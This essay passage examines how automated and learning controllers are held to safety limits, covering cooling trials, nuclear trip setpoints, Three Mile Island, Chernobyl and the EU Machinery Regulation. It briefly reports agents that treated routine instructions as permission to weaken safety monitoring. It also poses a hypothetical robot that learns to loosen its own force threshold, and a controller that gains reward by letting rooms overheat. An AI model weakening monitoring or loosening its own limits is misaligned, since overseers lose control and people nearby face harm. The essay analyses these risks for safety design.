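The building managers had never had to write every constraint in mathematical form before. In their first attempts, the constraints sometimes conflicted and left the program with no permitted action. At other times, the researchers noticed that the constraints forbade the program from taking actions that were taken under the conventional rules. The researchers worked with Trane to relax the constraints.

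This was reasonable, since the conventional system was already operating outside those constraints. But people found the problems by looking for actions that the constraints had blocked. That method finds limits that are too tight but misses those that are too loose, because they block nothing. If people review only the limits that cause trouble, the limits will tend to get looser over time, even though the program never changes one itself.

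The trials had strong arrangements for human override. An operator had to flip a switch before the program could take control. The building returned to its conventional rules if the program exceeded a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. The researchers or Trane could also disable the program, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the program could resume, as with the manual reset on a boiler.

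Whether a program that adjusts setpoints can also change safety limits depends on what else it can access. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its software agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. A program that can output only 12 cooling settings cannot weaken monitoring, but an agent with general access to a plant's computers might be able to.

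### A data centre that learned from its own logs

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 test of a program in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The program controlled the fans and water valves of the units that blow cold air into the rooms. Whereas the Yokkaichi program practised on a simulator, this one learned from 15 to 20 months of past operating data, so it never had to experiment on the working servers.

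The air supplied to the servers was supposed to stay below 25 °C. Instead of forbidding higher temperatures outright, the researchers built a penalty into the reward. For each temperature sensor in the cold aisles, the penalty is

β × ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius and β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

| Temperature | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 23 °C | 0.13β |
| 25 °C | 0.69β |
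| 27 °C | 2.13β |

The penalty starts before the air reaches the temperature limit. Well above the limit, it grows by roughly β per degree. The program also loses reward for using energy, so if β were too small, it could get more reward by letting the room overheat than by running the fans faster. The opening section described the same problem with penalties for accidents.

The researchers tested this on a small installation of 22 servers with a stricter limit of 22 °C. Multiplying the penalty by 5 and by 10 made little difference to energy use, and the temperature stayed below the limit both times. Two other learning methods saved energy but let the air get too warm.

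A separate check may be safer than relying on the reward alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a method in which a program learns to imitate existing control and a later step corrects its unsafe actions. This method led to far fewer temperature violations than adjusting the reward, and still saved substantial power.

Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21 percent in the production data centre, with no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours. The operator increased the program's authority in stages. At first it controlled four cooling units per room while conventional controllers ran the others. It later controlled six, and finally all ten or eleven.

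There is less evidence for full control than the total hours suggest. The published comparisons with all units under the program's control lasted one day in one room and a little over two days in the other. The longest comparison ran each type of controller for two weeks but involved only four units. During that test, the conventionally controlled units could have compensated for some mistakes.

### What the savings figures measure

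The reported savings vary widely, partly because the researchers and companies measured different things.

| System | Reported saving | Compared with | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | 40% of steam for level control | Manual control | The vendor and its customer |
| Google, 2018 | About 30% of cooling energy | The sites' earlier efficiency | Google |
| Two buildings, 2022 | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | Conventional rules on alternating days | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
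| Chinese data centre, 2024 | 14–21% of cooling-unit energy, relative to server energy | Conventional controllers on other days | University researchers and a company that helped fund the work |

The Yokkaichi and Google figures come only from the companies involved. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's earlier figure of 40 percent because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it. The results from the Chinese data centre appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, but some authors worked for the company that partly funded the research.

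Luo and colleagues made the fairest comparison. They alternated daily between the program and the conventional rules for three months at each site, excluded the first two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. Trane had also tuned the conventional rules beforehand. This tougher comparison probably contributed to the smaller savings, although the buildings also differed from data centres.

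A percentage can also exaggerate how much electricity a site saves overall. In one of the Chinese server rooms, the cooling units' consumption fell from about 4.3 to 3.4 percent of the servers' consumption. The cooling units used 21 percent less electricity, but the saving was less than 1 percent of what the servers used. These figures exclude the equipment that chills the water, although the researchers found no noticeable effect on it.

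Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve. Safety records call for similar caution. A year without trouble on one column, or 2,000 hours in two server rooms, is encouraging but cannot show that a controller fails as rarely as engineers require of a shutdown system.

### The December 2025 guidance

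Cybersecurity agencies from seven countries have issued joint, voluntary advice on using AI in operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers uses from maintenance forecasts to direct control. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre led the work, with partners including the British, Canadian and German agencies.

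The agencies are most cautious about AI that acts directly on equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise companies to limit direct AI control when no person is involved in the decisions. When AI updates the control logic, they want points at which a person must intervene. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the state of the plant could trigger the intervention.

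Where companies require human approval matters, because a controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and a person asked to approve all of them would soon stop examining each one. Google introduced direct control because carrying out recommendations took too much work. Staff at Yokkaichi say a person cannot operate both valves at once, so requiring approval for every movement would remove much of the controller's benefit.

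A person could more realistically review changes to the program or its limits. Luo and colleagues developed a test that could support such a review. They changed one setting in a real situation, such as the number of chillers running, and checked whether the program predicted the right effect. Early versions' predictions hardly changed with the settings, even though they looked accurate overall. The combined test score became the main basis for deciding whether to use a new model.

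CISA and its partners also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They say companies should decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before this happens. The agencies recognise that people may lose the skills they need to take over, and recommend training them to check the AI against other evidence, including other sensors and their own senses. They say large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings.

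### From fixed thresholds to anomaly detection

The agencies write in their guidance that as a company's processes mature, its software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection. An anomaly detector learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when something differs from it, so in effect it learns its own threshold.

A detector that has learned how a system normally behaves can find faults that a fixed threshold misses. If one had learned how the level in Buncefield's Tank 912 normally rose during a delivery, it would have flagged the stuck gauge's flat reading.

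A detector that sets its alarm threshold from recent data can miss faults that a fixed threshold would catch. Suppose a process normally runs at 80 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the past month's average, or 83 °C. If dirt builds up in the equipment and raises the temperature by 1 °C a month, the average rises too, and so does the threshold. After a year the process is running at 92 °C and the threshold is about 95 °C. A fixed limit of 90 °C would have stopped the process about two months earlier.

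Whether a system is running normally does not always indicate whether it is safe. A detector trained mostly on steady running may raise false alarms during a start-up, and the agencies warn that such errors can distract operators and cause needless downtime. Learned thresholds are also harder to inspect. An inspector can test whether a switch trips at 90 °C, but checking a learned threshold also requires knowing what data it came from and when it last changed.

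The sentence is about thresholds in software, so a company could follow it and still keep a separate shutdown system with a fixed trip point. The detector could then warn earlier of unusual faults, and the fixed trip would still stop the process if the detector had come to classify a dangerous temperature as normal.

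## Nuclear reactor protection and the operators who overrode it

A protection system shuts a reactor down by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, compares a safety system to the net under a tightrope walker, because the plant can run normally without it. Just after shutdown, the fuel still gives off about 6 percent of its full-power heat, and an hour later it gives off more than 1 percent, so pumps must keep cooling it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back that cooling because they misread the state of the reactor. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators blocked protections to complete a test, although later investigators attributed much of the accident to the reactor's design.

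### From analytical limit to trip setpoint

A trip setpoint is the reading at which a shutdown should begin. Engineers derive it from the safety limit that protects the fuel or the pipework. Their accident analysis assumes that protection starts when a measurement reaches a value called the analytical limit. The analysis normally ignores instrument error, so the setpoint has to be stricter than that limit.

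NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, endorses an industry standard for calculating the difference. Errors that always push a reading the same way count in full. Independent random errors partly cancel, so engineers take the square root of the sum of their squares. For a trip on high pressure, a simple version is

highest setpoint = analytical limit − b − √(r² + d²)

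where b is the one-way error, r the random error and d the drift, which is the gradual change in an instrument between calibrations.

Suppose the analytical limit is 2,400 psi, the random error is 12 psi, and heat during an accident could make the sensor read 7 psi too low. The manufacturer says the instrument drifts by up to 0.25 percent of its range every six months, which is 2.5 psi for a range of 1,000 psi. Technicians calibrate it every 24 months, so it can drift for four of these periods between calibrations.

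| Assumption | Drift over 24 months | Drift and random error combined | Highest setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in each period is independent | 5 psi | 13 psi | 2,380 psi |
| Drift is always in the same direction | 10 psi | 15.6 psi | 2,377 psi |

NRC staff and the industry have discussed at length which assumption to use. The choice makes little difference here, but it would matter more for an accurate instrument that drifts a lot.

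Engineers must be 95 percent confident that each estimate of random error covers at least 95 percent of errors. For errors in one direction, they can use the largest of 59 measured errors, because the chance that all 59 fall outside the worst 5 percent is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. If they have too little data, they must choose a cautious bound and document their reasons.

Technicians later check where the instrument actually trips. If they had set it to 2,370 psi, they might accept anything from 2,362 to 2,378. A trip at 2,350 would protect the reactor sooner than necessary, but the staff would still have to investigate at once because the instrument may be failing. A high estimate of the instrument's errors gives a safer setpoint, but it also widens the band of acceptable test results and could hide a faulty instrument. The standard therefore treats larger estimates as conservative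 for the setpoint and smaller ones as conservative for the test.

### Who may change a setpoint

A US reactor's most important setpoints are in its technical specifications, which are part of its licence. To change one, the company normally asks NRC for a licence amendment. NRC can instead approve a setpoint control program, which lets the company revise the numbers itself, using a calculation method that NRC has accepted. This resembles the approved formulas in machines that set their own limits, except that people do the calculation. In Britain, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a draft revision of the rules its inspectors work from, bases trip settings mainly on analysis of the accidents that the plant must withstand.

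A few setpoints move during operation. At Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2, low pressure in a steam generator trips the reactor because it may mean a steam pipe has broken. Pressure also falls during an ordinary shutdown, so operators may lower the setpoint by hand as long as it stays within 200 psi of the actual pressure. The NRC's specifications for the plant require the setpoint to rise automatically when the pressure rises again, so the equipment can tighten this limit by itself but only a person can loosen it.

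### Core protection calculators

The same reactor, which started up in December 1978, was the first in the US to use core protection calculators, computers that work out how close the fuel is to damage.

Water normally carries heat away from the surface of the fuel rods. If too much heat flows through that surface, a film of steam forms and insulates the rod, which then overheats. Engineers express the margin as a ratio:

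ratio = heat flow at which the film would form / actual heat flow at the hottest point

No instrument measures this ratio directly, so the calculators continuously update it from control rod positions and live readings of power, pressure, temperature and water flow. A plant could instead set a separate fixed limit on each of those four readings, but each limit would have to assume unfavourable values of the other three.

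Suppose the reactor must trip when the ratio falls to 1.25. If the hottest point gives off 100 watts per square centimetre and the film would form at 150, the ratio is 1.5. If a pump then slows so that the film would form at 120, the ratio drops to 1.2 and the reactor trips, even though its power has not changed. The calculators also trip the reactor if any part of a fuel rod produces too much heat per unit of length, because that could melt the fuel from the inside.

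The protection system calculates its own margin using a fixed rule in the plant's licence. Staff may adjust certain constants, which the NRC describes. Some calibrate the calculators against more accurate measurements, and others reduce the calculated margin to allow for uncertainty or broken equipment. Operators can bypass the trip only at a very small fraction of full power. The system removes the bypass automatically as power rises, so it doesn't rely on someone remembering to do so, whereas Buncefield relied on someone remembering the test lever.

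Each reactor has four calculators, and two must reach the trip point to shut it down. This protects against one faulty calculator, but not against a mistake in the program all four share or a wrong constant that staff enter in all of them.

The calculators' poor early operating record drew complaints. A critic whose comments are in NRC's files wrote that similar microcomputers typically failed about once in 10,000 hours, and that the Arkansas hardware seemed to fail more often. The critic wanted a comparison with Calvert Cliffs 2, a similar reactor with a hard-wired protection system. Six more US reactors, at San Onofre, Waterford and Palo Verde, nevertheless adopted the calculators. Nuclear Engineering International cites a 2005 report that Palo Verde's licence required a shutdown because the calculators were inoperable.

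The seven reactors have operated for more than 250 reactor-years combined without a core meltdown. This record is reassuring about the plants as a whole but is weaker evidence that the calculators are reliable, because emergencies in which only they could have protected the fuel are very rare. The failures above led to lost time and electricity, but none was a failure to trip.

### Three Mile Island and the rising gauge

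At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape.

A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

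Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. No instrument showed the water level around the fuel, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor in which a cushion of steam controls the pressure. This works in normal operation, but the stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser, so water surged up into the tank on its way out. Water at 580 °F stays liquid at the reactor's normal pressure of about 2,150 psi but boils below about 1,330 psi. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere began to boil, and the steam pushed still more water into the pressuriser. The gauge therefore rose while the reactor was losing water.

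The operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, they shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The leak continued until someone closed a backup valve two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began, and about half of the core melted.

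The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the emergency cooling had stayed on. It also thought the low pressure should have alerted the operators to the leak, but it blamed their training, confusing procedures and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

The commission also found that an earlier incident had given the industry a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and its fuel was unharmed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to tell operators when to leave the emergency cooling pumps running. The crew at Three Mile Island had not received this advice when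 their own relief valve stuck open. Two crews making the same mistake is good evidence that the problem went beyond the individuals on shift.

### What caused the Chernobyl explosion

On the night of 25–26 April 1986, the crew of Chernobyl Unit 4, in Soviet Ukraine, was testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had disconnected the emergency cooling system and blocked the trip that would have shut down the reactor when its turbines stopped. With the trip blocked, they could have repeated the test.

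The test plan called for a thermal power of at least 700 megawatts. Power accidentally fell to about 30 megawatts, and the crew withdrew most of the control rods but could raise it only to about 200. Operating rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but later calculations put the actual number at about eight.

At 01:23:40 someone pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons. As the rods came down, the graphite displaced water at the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so power there rose. The added heat boiled more water, and in this type of reactor, steam bubbles raise the power further. The reactor exploded within seconds. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months.

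Soviet officials at first blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident, and the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, largely accepted this in 1986. INSAG's second report on the accident, *INSAG-7* (1992), revised several of the charges against the operators.

| What the crew did | The charge in 1986 | *INSAG-7* in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
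| Disconnected emergency cooling | Breach of the rules | Did not contribute to the accident |
| Blocked the turbine trip | Breach of the rules | Procedures allowed it at such low power |
| Ran the reactor at 200 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule had forbidden it |
| Left too few rods in the core | Breach of the rules | Still a breach, but operators had no convenient reading of the number |

INSAG now gave more weight to the reactor's instability and the design of its control rods. Tests at another plant had revealed the effect of the graphite in the rods in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it. INSAG still criticised the crew for continuing the test in a condition that nobody had analysed, and found that the poor safety culture extended well beyond the control room.

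The blocked protections are therefore evidence of a careless attitude but not the main cause. The most important limit, the number of rods in the core, had no automatic trip for the operators to block. At Arkansas, a computer was already continuously calculating the margin to fuel damage and could shut down the reactor. Chernobyl's designers relied on a written rule to keep enough rods in the core, and they did not make clear to the operators how important this was for a safe shutdown.

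### Rules for starting and stopping protective actions

Some of the rules people associate with these accidents predate them. A 1971 US standard, which the NRC made part of its regulations, required a protective action to run to completion once it had started, after which an operator had to act deliberately to return the system to normal. At Three Mile Island, the rule did not stop the operators from cutting back the pumps, because the automatic action was complete once the pumps were running.

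The NRC therefore restricted when operators could stop the emergency pumps. In April 1979, it told plants with similar reactors that operators should not override automatic safety equipment unless leaving it on would make the plant unsafe. One condition for stopping the pumps was that they had run for 20 minutes and the coolant was at least 50 °F below its boiling point. At 1,000 psi, where water boils at about 545 °F, the coolant had to be at or below 495 °F. Because this test used both temperature and pressure, a misleading pressuriser level alone could no longer justify stopping the pumps. The NRC also required a direct indication of whether relief valves were open.

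Operators have more freedom to start protection than to stop it. The NRC describes the manual trip at Arkansas as a redundant channel alongside the automatic ones. Under the British principles quoted in ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), operators can start safety systems, but the design should prevent them from negating a correct safety action.

ONR also expects protection to work without human help for about 30 minutes. Operators may act sooner, but designers generally cannot count on them to do so when showing that the plant can survive a fault. The equipment must therefore be large enough to last that long. A pump that delivers 1,000 gallons a minute, for example, needs a supply of 30,000 gallons. Boeing, by contrast, could assume that pilots would respond to MCAS immediately.

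European regulators use the same 30 minutes but start counting from the initial fault, while ONR counts from when the operator is made aware of it. If the first alarm sounds ten minutes after the fault, protection must last 30 minutes from the fault under the European rule and 40 under the British one. For work outside the control room, IAEA guidance suggests 60 minutes. If a European design depends on an operator acting within the first 30 minutes, the company must justify it, write a clear procedure and have operators practise regularly in a full simulator, much as Bainbridge recommended.

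A crew may need more than 30 minutes to understand what is happening. At Three Mile Island, operators took more than two hours to stop the leak. ONR therefore also requires an analysis showing that operators have enough time to detect the fault, diagnose it, plan a response and carry it out. The 30-minute assumption does not apply to severe accidents, for which analysts use realistic estimates of what people can do.

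### When the automation is wrong

Restricting override also removes a defence against faulty automation. The Lufthansa pilots had to disable a protection that was pushing their aircraft down, and the pilots of the 737 MAX needed a better way to stop MCAS. ONR's principle protects only a *correct* safety action, so somebody has to judge whether the action is correct. The operators at Three Mile Island thought they were correcting an excess of water. Their concern had a basis, because emergency pumps that run unnecessarily can overfill the pressuriser and force water out through its valves.

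A protection system that activates needlessly usually does much less harm in a reactor than in an aircraft. An unnecessary shutdown interrupts electricity generation, and unnecessary cooling water normally leaves operators time to investigate. Designers also analyse in advance what happens if the emergency pumps start by mistake. Operators can still stop the pumps, but they must first check specified conditions. This lets them correct a false activation while making it harder to act on one misleading gauge.

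I find no such reply for a badly designed protective action.

At Chernobyl, the shutdown itself raised the power too quickly for anyone to notice and override it in time. Restricting operators' ability to override a protective action is therefore justified only if engineers have shown that the action is safe in every condition the reactor can reach.

### Regulators on AI in control and protection

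This would be hard to show for a learning program. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024) sets out principles on behalf of the Canadian, British and US regulators, but it is not formal guidance. Lee and White point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic of today's protection circuits and readily notice when one misbehaves. Operators have no such insight into many AI systems, and may stop checking the ones they come to trust.

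Lee and White placed AI-optimised control and protection in the category where failure matters most and people have the least time to check the output. Such a program must either work properly or have a more robust system to contain its failures. They wrote that no method existed to quantify how likely an AI component was to fail, so a designer could not assign it a failure probability the way process plants do for a shutdown channel. They suggested using conventional equipment to restrict the AI's outputs, and said that some uses may be too dangerous to justify.

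AI can also affect a reactor's protection system without being part of it. In one example, a program recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip may also trip the reactor, so the protection system has to work more often than its designers intended.

The paper leaves any future rules or guidance on AI to each regulator's usual process. The US and British regulators have since said more about how they will apply their existing rules.

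In the US, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review of the agency's regulations and more than 500 guides found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. The NRC still stated this position in November 2026, on a page that calls the technology "super intelligence", following [a presidential order](#).

 

An NRC official quoted in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) said the regulations were flexible enough, but that verifying whether an AI system is explainable was more complicated. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues write in *GURU* (2026) that the review expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. Their company develops an AI system of this kind, so they have an interest in this reading.

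The NRC is also considering reactors that run with less human involvement. In May 2026 it proposed separate rules for very small reactors in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* reports that the NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation. To qualify for the proposed rules, a reactor could hold no more than 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel material, and an accident could expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation. These conditions would limit the harm from a failure, whether or not the automation used AI.

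In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the same principles to AI as to any other technology. In July 2026, it consulted on revised principles that replace the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems" (ONR, 2026). The summary of the changes includes no separate rule for AI. The final version of the principles is due by the end of 2026.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report that ONR commissioned from the safety consultancy, is more specific about programs that keep learning. It says a company would have to show that every change the program could make to its own behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers likely to be infeasible in most cases. The report mostly assumes programs that finish learning before anyone uses them.

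## The European rule against machines changing their own safety limits

The European Union has written a specific rule for machinery that uses programs that learn, whereas British and US nuclear regulators apply their general rules to such programs. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, restricts the changes that a machine or its operators can make to its safety settings. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive.

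The Regulation covers most machines with powered moving parts, such as industrial robots, presses and saws, as well as safety components sold separately, including software. It does not cover aircraft or most road vehicles, or machinery made for nuclear installations if compliance might undermine nuclear safety. In the preamble, the European Union says that some machines can now learn new actions and become more autonomous, and that the old directive did not fully cover such technology.

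### What the machine may not change

The rule is point (d) of Annex III, section 1.2.1, which lists requirements for control systems. It requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then modify settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.

Suppose a robot that stacks boxes stops whenever it presses against something with more than 100 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms. The arm often bumps into boxes, and every stop slows the work. A program rewarded for speed might learn to raise the threshold to 150 newtons. If that could injure a worker, the manufacturer has to make the change impossible. The program is still allowed to learn a route on which the arm touches fewer boxes.

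The Regulation accounts for machines that change in use. The risk assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee, when the machine is sold, from the way its behaviour is meant to evolve. The law firm Gowling WLG likewise writes in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) that a machine's behaviour may evolve only within defined limits.

The rule covers the learning phase, when engineers may want to loosen limits so that a program can explore. They cannot do this where people might get hurt, but a looser limit may endanger nobody in an empty, fenced cell. The Regulation also exempts machinery built for temporary research use in laboratories.

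Point (d) is badly worded. It bans changes to "settings or rules generated by the machinery" or by operators, which could be read as protecting only the settings that the machine or its operators created, and not the manufacturer's own. That would make little sense. The same section later repeats the ban with a comma after "rules", so that "generated" clearly refers to the modifications. The second version also requires that such modifications be "prevented", so a warning in the manual would not be enough.

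### Who counts as an operator

An operator is anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. The rule therefore covers a technician who wants to shorten a robot's safety distance because the robot keeps stopping unnecessarily. At Buncefield, everyone in the control room could change the alarm settings. A manufacturer bound by section 1.2.1 would have to block such changes wherever they could create a hazard.

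The legal duty falls on the manufacturer. Section 1.2.1 governs the design of the control system, and the Regulation's penalties apply to manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors. A worker who bypasses the design does not break this rule, although member states may set their own requirements for using machinery safely.

A factory that alters a machine in a way its manufacturer did not foresee may have to assess the machine again from the beginning. This applies only if the change is a "substantial modification", which must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Shortening a safety distance might not meet that definition even if it is dangerous, which makes it more important for the manufacturer to block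 the change.

With robots, it can be hard to tell the manufacturer from the operator. A company that combines an arm, a gripper and a scanner into a working robot cell is often the cell's manufacturer, so it carries out the risk assessment and sets the safety distance. Someone who only installs the finished cell is an operator. A company that does both can choose the distance during its risk assessment, but it must not let its installers shorten it to a dangerous level afterwards.

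### Changes that create no hazard

The ban applies only to modifications that could lead to hazardous situations, so it appears to allow harmless ones. Making a limit stricter is usually harmless, but a forklift that learns to brake more readily might drop its load or get hit from behind.

A machine might also loosen a limit within a range that the manufacturer has already assessed. Suppose the risk assessment shows that a robot is safe at up to 1 metre per second, and the robot starts with a speed limit of 0.8. The manufacturer would already have dealt with any hazard created by raising the limit to 0.9. The opening section calls this degree of self-setting tuning within bounds, and the Regulation seems to permit it.

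The exception is narrow because the word "could" covers changes that are only potentially dangerous. The manufacturer must also judge the changes before the sale, so it cannot leave that judgment to the program during use. If a program were free to rewrite its limits, the manufacturer would have to show that every possible change was safe, which Adelard thought would probably be infeasible in most nuclear cases.

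The European Union defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, but does not define a hazardous situation. Manufacturers and inspectors could therefore disagree about whether slightly reducing a safety margin creates one. The manufacturer chose the margin to allow for errors, so reducing it leaves less protection against them. A manufacturer might still argue that a small change endangers nobody if the limit is well below the point where harm begins.

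Annex III also lets a manufacturer fall short of a requirement that the state of the art makes impossible to meet, as long as the machine comes as close as possible. This exception would be hard to invoke here, because manufacturers can already build machines that don't change their own safety limits.

### A robot that recalculates its distance from a worker

Some robots work without a fence and stop when a person comes too close. The smallest safe distance depends on how far the person and the robot can each move before the robot has stopped. A simple version of the calculation is

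distance = h(t + s) + r·t + d + c

where h is the person's walking speed, t the time the system takes to react, s the time the robot then takes to stop, r the robot's speed, d the distance it travels while stopping, and c an allowance for such things as measurement errors.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, travelling 0.15 metres as it brakes. In those 0.4 seconds the person can cover 0.64 metres, and the robot moves 0.1 metres before it begins to brake. Adding the braking distance and 0.2 metres of allowances brings the total to 1.09 metres.

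If the robot always brakes equally hard, the distance changes with its speed as follows.

| Robot speed | Stopping time | Stopping distance | Distance from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.04 m | 0.69 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.15 m | 1.09 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 s | 0.6 m | 2.12 m |

A robot with one fixed distance for all these speeds would have to use 2.12 metres, so it would stop for people who were in no danger from a slow-moving arm.

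When the robot slows from 1 to 0.5 metres per second and cuts its distance to 0.69 metres, it changes a safety limit in the ordinary sense. A strict inspector could say that the manufacturer should have established that limit in advance. Annex III also says that people must be able to adjust protective devices only by an intentional action, and no one intentionally sets each new distance.

The better reading is that the robot is applying a fixed rule. Point (d) forbids modifying "settings or rules", and here the formula and its constants stay as the manufacturer set them. In its risk assessment, the manufacturer can establish a limit by approving a formula or by choosing a number. Annex III also allows some physical guards to adjust automatically, so it does not contain a ban on all automatic adjustment. The clause about intentional action is most naturally read as a precaution against someone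 accidentally moving a scanner or changing its configuration.

This reading still leaves some recalculations that the rule should forbid. The table shows four changes, starting from 1.09 metres.

| What the robot does | New distance | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Slows to 0.5 m/s | 0.69 m | Allowed, as the approved formula applied to a new speed |
| Uses the person's measured speed of 0.8 m/s instead of 1.6 | 0.77 m | Allowed only if the manufacturer approved this and assessed the risk |
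| Learns that people here usually walk at 1 m/s, and makes that the constant | 0.85 m | Forbidden |
| Detects worn brakes and allows 0.4 s and 0.2 m for stopping | 1.30 m | Probably allowed, because the distance grows |

Using the measured speed is risky because people can speed up. Someone who goes from 0.8 to 1.6 metres per second just as the robot starts to react will cover up to 0.32 metres more than the robot calculated. The manufacturer would have to account for how quickly a person can accelerate.

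The learned constant fails for a similar reason. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 0.24 metres more than the robot had allowed for, which exceeds the entire 0.2-metre allowance, so the robot could still be moving when they met. The constant fails even though most people walk more slowly, because the rule's test is whether the change *could* lead to a hazardous situation.

A manufacturer could also use the argument about fixed rules to defend an unsafe method, by saying that the machine was merely applying a formula. The adaptive methods in the section on experiments follow fixed formulas too. A sensible test is whether the manufacturer can calculate, before the sale, the smallest margin that the formula will produce in each situation and show that this margin is safe. The robot's distance formula passes this test, while a method that can reduce its margin to zero after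 a quiet period fails. A method that never goes below its starting margin might pass.

Even an approved formula can give a dangerous result if a sensor is wrong. MCAS never changed its own rules, so a ban on such changes would not have stopped it, even if the ban had applied to aircraft. Other parts of section 1.2.1 are closer to what went wrong on the MAX. They say that neither a fault in the hardware or logic nor reasonably foreseeable human error may lead to a hazardous situation. The section does not specifically require an independent monitor, although a manufacturer may need one to meet these requirements.

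### What "self-evolving" means

Section 1.2.1 has further requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products, must check safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function, as well as such systems built into a machine. A company does not have to repeat the assessment just because it builds an already assessed component into its machine.

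The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a program that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear whether it covers a neural network that engineers train and then freeze. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the opacity and unpredictability that worry regulators come from training, whether or not the program learns afterwards. Gowling WLG also expects any machinery that uses machine learning for a safety function to need assessment by a notified body.

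The preamble supports both sides. It cites dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for the independent check, and a frozen network can have all four. But it excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that only carries out programmed functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual way. Intertek's view is also open to the objection that, if every trained model counted, the word "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning". Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would benefit from the wider reading.

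On the wider reading, a notified body must always assess the robot vision system that Thumm and colleagues developed, a trained network with safety margins that stay fixed in use. On the narrower reading, the system would probably be on a less strict list, with other devices that detect people. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), manufacturers may certify their own products on that list only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that lets a manufacturer presume it has met the law. Until one covers learned vision systems, the manufacturer would need a notified body on either reading.

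### Keeping the machine within its task and correcting it

A self-evolving machine's control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Unlike the ban on changing settings, this rule has no exception for harmless cases. A delivery robot that takes a shortcut it has learned through a storeroom outside its permitted area breaks the rule even if the storeroom is empty. It is also easier to test whether the robot stays within its area than to test how it chooses its route.

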